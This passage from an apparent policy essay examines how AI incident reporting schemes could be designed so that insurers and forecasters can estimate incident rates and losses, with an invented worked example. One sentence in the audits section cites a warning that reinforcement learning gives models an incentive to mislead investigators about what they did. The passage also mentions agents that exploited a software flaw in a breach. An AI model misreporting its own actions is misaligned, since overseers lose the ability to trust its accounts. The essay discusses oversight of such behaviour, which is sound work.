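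However, some causes persist across versions. Atherton notes that many incidents in the mid-2026 batch resemble earlier ones, including scams, errors in legal documents and chatbot-related harms. Lawyers were still filing invented citations in 2026, years after the problem became widely known. Excessive permissions and missing backups don't disappear with a new model either. Editors and journalists may find familiar kinds of failure easier to recognise, which weakens this evidence a little. The evidence also doesn't show that these failures recur at the same rate.

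The cost per incident probably changes more slowly than the frequency of incidents, since a given injury should cost about the same whichever model caused it. A claim involving an obsolete system can therefore still help an insurer estimate the cost of future claims, unless newer agents make larger mistakes of the same kind. Recent claims are a better guide to frequency than old ones.

Giving recent claims more weight makes an estimate less precise. If an insurer receives 40 claims a year and halves the weight of each claim every six months, its estimate of frequency will never be more precise than one based on about 58 equally weighted claims, however long it waits. An estimate based on 58 claims would get a credibility of only 0.23.

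## Design choices that would make AI incident data usable

The EU's AI Act, ASRS, MAUDE and breach notification laws serve different purposes, but their records leave analysts with similar problems:

| Regime | Under-reporting | Consistency of classification | Actuarial use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Unknown; reports on high-risk systems are probably not due until December 2027 | One definition of a serious incident, with vague terms and no final guidance | None yet |
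| ASRS | Unknown, and it differs between jobs and kinds of event | Analysts use one taxonomy, but fully code only a minority of reports | Minimum counts, but no rates |
| MAUDE | Probably heavy, with no reliable current figure | Poor in places; some deaths appear as injuries or malfunctions | Warning signs about particular products, but no rates |
| Breach notification | Probably heavy, and it differs between states | Varies with the law, and many entries lack a size | Frequency of large breaches and which companies are most at risk, but little on cost |

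None of these regimes collects exposure data alongside its reports. A new AI scheme could avoid many of these problems fairly cheaply if its designers settle the details early. The OECD's proposal, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), warns that aligning countries' schemes after they have started would be costly.

### Triggers, reporters and immunity

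A law can require reports of harm only, or of near misses as well. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Wei and Heim, cites a hospital study in which about 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. If AI is similar, a law that covers only harm would leave out most of the events needed for precursor analysis. But someone would have to sort the extra reports, and insurers would never pay for most of the events.

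The main objection to including near misses is that the term is vague. An agent that drafts a wrong payment and corrects it a second later has arguably had a near miss. It would be clearer to list reportable events, such as "a payment outside the agent's authority that a bank or an employee stopped". Exact wording matters because companies use loopholes. Some US states exempted breaches of encrypted data from notification, and companies did not report breaches even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. Wei and Heim cite a finding that consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

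The next choice is who has to report. In a European Commission poll, 81% of consumers who reported a product problem told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and only 10% told a government agency. The company that sells an AI product will therefore often hear about a failure before the model's developer does. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) adds that developers have trouble observing incidents with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It argues that reporting duties should cover the whole supply chain.

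When more groups report incidents, there are more duplicate reports, and the groups report at different rates. Giving each incident a shared number lets analysts identify the duplicates. To keep trends comparable, they can calculate rates from one group's reports, such as those from product vendors, and use the other groups' reports to find incidents that group missed.

Immunity from penalties, which ASRS offers for some violations, could make people more candid, but the regulator gives up some of its power to punish. The benefit may not carry over from aviation. US railways have a similar confidential scheme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies took part, and some withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests a stronger incentive, a deposit that developers get back gradually if they take part in good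 faith. Either scheme would change the probability that an incident is reported, so a regulator should measure that probability before and after introducing the scheme.

### Counting, dating and costing an incident

If a faulty update makes AI purchasing agents at 40 companies pay some invoices twice, a database could record one incident, 40 or thousands. The most useful rule is probably to record one incident per fault per company, with a fault number that links the 40 records and a field for how many payments or people each incident affected. An insurer could then estimate ordinary claims from the 40 incidents and use the fault number to study failures that affect many companies at once.

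A company often can't tell whether its fault is the same as another company's, so an analyst who sees all the reports would have to assign the fault numbers and sometimes revise them. The rule for deciding which faults are the same can be slightly arbitrary and still be good enough for statistics, as long as it stays the same.

Each record also needs the dates when the incident occurred, was discovered and was reported. The Australian government learned of the Medicare portal breach about three months after it happened. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach before telling the government. Discovery must have taken about two months, so reporting the breach as soon as it was discovered would have shortened the delay by only one month.

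Dates are easy to collect, but companies may object that they don't know when a failure began. Trout and colleagues point out that agents often fail silently, producing plausible but wrong output. The reporting template by Sidhu and colleagues handles this well by having the reporter mark each date as known, estimated or unknown.

Incident reports should include a loss figure to measure severity, though current AI incident laws don't require one. The first figure will often be wrong, because companies recover money and lawsuits take years, so the form should separate gross losses from recoveries and ask for an update after a year. Companies will worry that a plaintiff could use the figure in court. Reporting a range, such as $50,000 to $100,000, would reduce that risk and still be precise enough for most pricing. Some harms can't sensibly be given a dollar value, and the form should let the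 reporter say so, because entering zero would make the average loss look too low.

Model and version identifiers let analysts separate old systems from new ones and find customers who share a model. Recording them requires better logging, especially for products that combine several models. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety policies of 11 AI companies and found that only Microsoft and NVIDIA explicitly covered downstream attribution, the tracing of outputs back to their source after release. Vendors may also want to hide which model they use. The regulator could give each model a code and keep the key confidential, since analysts only need to know that two products share a model.

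### Usage returns

A usage return is a regular statement of how much work a company's AI systems did, whether or not anything went wrong. It provides the exposure figure needed to calculate incident rates, and the company can also use it to report that it had no incidents. According to CSIS, a Lloyd's Market Association survey found that insurers "are remote to insureds' use of AI" and collect little usage data when they sell a policy.

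Adding a usage question to the incident form would not be enough, because only companies with incidents fill it in. The record would still lack usage data from companies without incidents.

For systems that customers use over the internet, the vendor usually has the usage data already and could file one return for all its customers. Companies that run open-weight models on their own computers would have to count their own use or answer a sample survey. Vendors will object that usage figures reveal their sales. A regulator could respond by publishing only the total for each class of products, though that wouldn't hide much in a class with two vendors.

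### Codes, checks and links to claims

Stable codes allow comparisons across years. To test whether the codes are applied consistently, two people could independently code a tenth of the reports, and the regulator could publish how often they agreed on each field. This takes staff time. The regulator can still add new codes, and if it applies both lists for a year, analysts can see how the old categories map onto the new ones. This addresses the main objection to stable codes, which is that AI changes faster than any list. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), a proposal from the think tank CSET, argues that people are more likely to use simple taxonomies than sophisticated ones.

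Audits and sample surveys estimate what the reports leave out. For wildlife strikes, Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of those on commercial aircraft were reported to the FAA, whereas GAO's figure for civil aircraft implies that as few as 20% were. The estimates cover different groups of aircraft and probably different years, but they imply very different corrections to the reported counts.

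An AI auditor could choose companies at random and search their logs for unreported incidents. Because companies will object to outsiders reading private data, the auditor can run an agreed search on a company's own computers and take away only the counts. This requires that the logs exist, and GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends specifying what data developers must preserve. Matias and Zhang warn that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to mislead investigators, so auditors also shouldn't rely on an agent's own account of what it did.

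Linking incident records to claims and lawsuits would show how many errors lead to a claim, which is the hardest number to estimate in test-based pricing. Someone has to match the records, and many lawsuits end years after the incident. Confidential settlements are the main difficulty, but an insurer knows what it paid and could give the amount to a shared database without naming anyone. Trout and colleagues say that US antitrust law doesn't prevent insurers from pooling claims data, and that the main obstacle is competition between them.

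Finally, insurers and researchers need access to the records. Someone has to remove identifying details, and companies fear that trade secrets will leak anyway. FAS, a US science policy group, proposes a reporting hub in which only government agencies could see sensitive system specifications. Insurers can estimate incident rates without those specifications. A workable compromise would be to publish incident rates for each class of system and let approved insurers and researchers see individual records without company names.

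### What the published proposals ask for

Most proposals for AI incident reporting say little about exposure or cost:

| Proposal | Exposure | Cost | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perset and colleagues | Optional, in broad bands | Optional | Included as hazards |
| Dixon and Frase | No | A category for financial harm, but no amount | Mandatory |
| Wei and Heim | No | No | Usually voluntary |
| Sidhu and colleagues | No | Optional | Left open |
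| GovAI | Not in its seven recommendations | Not in its seven recommendations | Mandatory |
| CSIS | No | A stated aim, but no field for it | Voluntary |
| Trout and colleagues | Collected separately by insurers | Estimated losses | Included |

The OECD framework has 29 fields, but only seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's role, the reporter's details, supporting material, severity and type of harm. A report could meet these requirements without giving a date, a loss or the system's name, although countries can make more fields mandatory. The field closest to a measure of exposure records how widely the system is deployed, with choices from "pilot project" to "widespread". One band covers anything from a single company to a city, so an analyst couldn't use the answers as a denominator for incident rates.

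Dixon and Frase ask for the "exposed population size", by which they mean the number of people harmed. That number helps measure severity but doesn't show how many people used the AI system safely. They also want an independent agency to investigate significant incidents, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for air accidents. Their form leaves out hazards that haven't yet led to an event, because too many such reports could overwhelm the reporting system.

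The template by Sidhu and colleagues is the best of these for dates and versions. It requires a model name and version, and it links first, follow-up and final reports with a shared number. Reporting economic damage is optional.

Wei and Heim focus more on designing institutions than on designing reporting forms. They argue that one scheme can rarely both help people learn and hold companies accountable, because companies share less with an authority that can fine them. GovAI concentrates on learning from failures at leading developers. It recommends covering training and internal use, investigating serious incidents independently and checking that developers fix what went wrong. These are good ways to prevent a repeat of the Hugging Face breach, which California officials said fell below the state's reporting threshold, but they wouldn't give an insurer a rate.

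CSIS has pricing in mind in its proposal for an incident database at NIST, the US standards agency. The database would have a voluntary track modelled on ASRS and a mandatory track for severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. CSIS expects actuaries to start estimating base rates once incidents accumulate by sector and use. Actuaries would also need exposure data, and the probability that an incident is reported to the voluntary track would probably be unknown, as it is for ASRS.

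The shared database that Trout and colleagues propose for insurers comes closest to meeting pricing needs. It would include estimated losses, the underlying model and the product version. It has no field for usage, but they separately recommend that insurers get usage figures from model providers. They also suggest that insurance regulators collect market-wide figures, possibly including premiums, loss ratios and the number of AI policies. Those figures would give a rough measure of exposure for insured companies, but not for uninsured ones.

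### Four objections

Reporting burdens small businesses that use AI agents, because they can't run compliance departments. If the vendor files the usage figures, though, each business only has to confirm every quarter that it had no incidents. At five minutes per confirmation, that takes each business 20 minutes a year, or about 270 hours in total for 800 businesses. Trout and colleagues also suggest limiting an AI scheme to general kinds of agent failure, since many industries already have their own reporting systems. A single point of contact would help too, like the one the US Coast Guard runs to forward reports of spills, rail accidents and other events to the right agency.

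Incident reports can expose secrets, though CSIS argues that this is less of a problem for AI than for cybersecurity, because attackers can do little with the news that an AI system approved a fraudulent invoice. That is true of most business errors, but less so of incidents like the Hugging Face breach, in which agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw. A regulator could withhold the technical details of such attacks and still release the date, the loss and the version.

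Incident reports can lead to lawsuits, so CSIS would protect them from freedom of information requests and from discovery, in which each side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents. Full protection could leave victims without evidence. A fairer rule would protect the report but not the underlying logs, payment records and emails, which victims could demand if there were no reporting scheme.

*Reporting rules discourage companies from looking for faults.* This is the most serious objection for anyone who wants accurate rates, because a company that doesn't search its logs will look safe. Arnold and Llerena note that if a duty to report arises only from a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, a company has a reason to skip it or do it badly. They suggest setting minimum requirements and letting companies combine and anonymise their reports. It would also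 help to ask each company what share of its logs it searched, because ten incidents found in 5% of the logs suggest a much higher rate than ten found in all of them.

### A minimum record and a usage return

Here is a record for an invented incident at a wholesaler, as it might stand in June 2027. The last column shows what each field contributes to a price or a forecast.

| Field | Entry | What it supplies |
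|---|---|---|
| Incident and fault number | Incident 418, one of three from fault 27 | Frequency, accumulation |
| Description | Purchasing agent paid 212 invoices twice | A basis for later recoding |
| Harm or near miss | Harm | Frequency; near misses feed precursor estimates |
| First occurrence | 3 March 2027, known | The period to which the incident belongs |
| Discovery | 14 March 2027, known | Time to discovery |
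| Report | 22 March 2027 | Reporting delay |
| Loss so far | $310,000 overpaid, $262,000 recovered, $14,000 in staff and legal costs; net $62,000 | Severity |
| Product, version and model code | Purchasing agent 4.2, model M-9 | System adjustment, accumulation |
| Sector, task and authority | Wholesale; payments up to $5,000 without approval | Sector adjustment, exposure class |
| Cause and harm codes | Repeated action; financial loss | Whether a policy covers it; trends by type |
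| Safeguards | Duplicate check switched off | System adjustment, conditional probability of harm |
| Claim or lawsuit | Insurance claim filed 2 April | Errors per claim |

The agent's vendor files the usage return for the first quarter of 2027:

| Field | Entry | What it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Customers using the agent all quarter | 800, or 200 deployment-years | Exposure |
| Payments made | 2.4 million | Exposure for payment errors |
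| Other tasks | 9 million | Exposure for other errors |
| Share of use on version 4.2 | One third | Rates by version |
| Customers reporting an incident | 6, from four faults | Frequency, accumulation |
| Customers confirming none | 754 | Limits on what is missing |
| Customers that did not answer | 40 | Limits on what is missing |
| Share of payment logs searched | 20% | How hard customers looked |

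Suppose the six incidents cost $300,000 in total. Dividing by 200 deployment-years gives three incidents per 100 deployment-years and a pure premium of $1,500.

An auditor then searches the full logs of 100 randomly chosen customers among the 794 that reported nothing, and finds that four had an incident. Applying that rate to all 794 gives about 32 unreported incidents, for a total of 38. The reporting probability is therefore about 16%, and the frequency is 19 per 100 deployment-years. If the unreported incidents cost $9,000 on average, the pure premium rises to $2,940. Because the audit found only four cases, the number of unreported incidents could plausibly be from nine to 79, which puts the pure premium between about $1,900 and $5,100.

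Many of those missing incidents may not matter to an insurer. If the customer bears the first $10,000 of each loss, and the reports include every loss above that amount and none below it, the insurer pays $240,000, or $1,200 per deployment-year. The audit would then leave the price unchanged.

A forecaster needs the audit much more. Suppose use grows to 2,000 deployment-years in 2028 and the frequency stays at 19 incidents per 100. The forecast is 380 incidents costing about $5.9 million. If a new law raises the reporting probability to 50%, the database will receive reports of 190 of them, compared with only 24 in 2027 at the first quarter's pace. Without the audit, a forecaster could easily conclude from the eightfold rise in reports that the product had become much more dangerous.

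The version field and fault number also keep analysts from counting one repeated fault as several when they compare versions. Suppose four of the six incidents happened on version 4.2, which had only a third of the use. Its incident rate is then four times the older version's. But three of those four incidents came from the same fault, leaving two separate faults on each version. Counted by fault, the newer version's rate is only twice as high, and with so few faults that difference could easily be chance.

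### Ranking the choices

This ranking is a judgement about how much worse an estimate would become if a scheme dropped one choice and kept the rest. Neighbouring choices could easily swap places.

| Choice | Rank for pricing | Rank for forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| Usage returns, including nil returns | 1 | 1 |
| Loss in money | 2 | 6 |
| Access for insurers and researchers | 3 | 3 |
| Links to claims and lawsuits | 4 | 11 |
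| Fixed unit of count | 5 | 5 |
| Audits and sample surveys | 6 | 2 |
| Model and version identifiers | 7 | 8 |
| Reports from vendors and deployers as well as developers | 8 | 7 |
| Separate dates | 9 | 4 |
| Stable, tested codes | 10 | 9 |
| Near misses | 11 | 10 |
| Immunity | 12 | 12 |

Usage returns come first in both columns because nothing else on the list can replace them, whereas an insurer without loss figures could still estimate them from similar claims.

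Insurers and forecasters differ most in how much they need incident records linked to claims. An insurer pays for claims, so it needs to know how many errors lead to them. Someone forecasting total harm wants to count losses whether or not anyone claims for them. Audits matter more to the forecaster because the total includes small and uninsured losses, which companies probably leave out most often.

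Dates also matter more for forecasting, because insurers know when their own claims arrived and can change their prices at the next renewal.

Near misses would rank higher for rare disasters, where precursor analysis may be the only way to estimate a rate. Immunity ranks last because its effect on reporting is uncertain and an audit can partly correct for unreported incidents. Near misses and immunity would both rank near the top for spotting new hazards.
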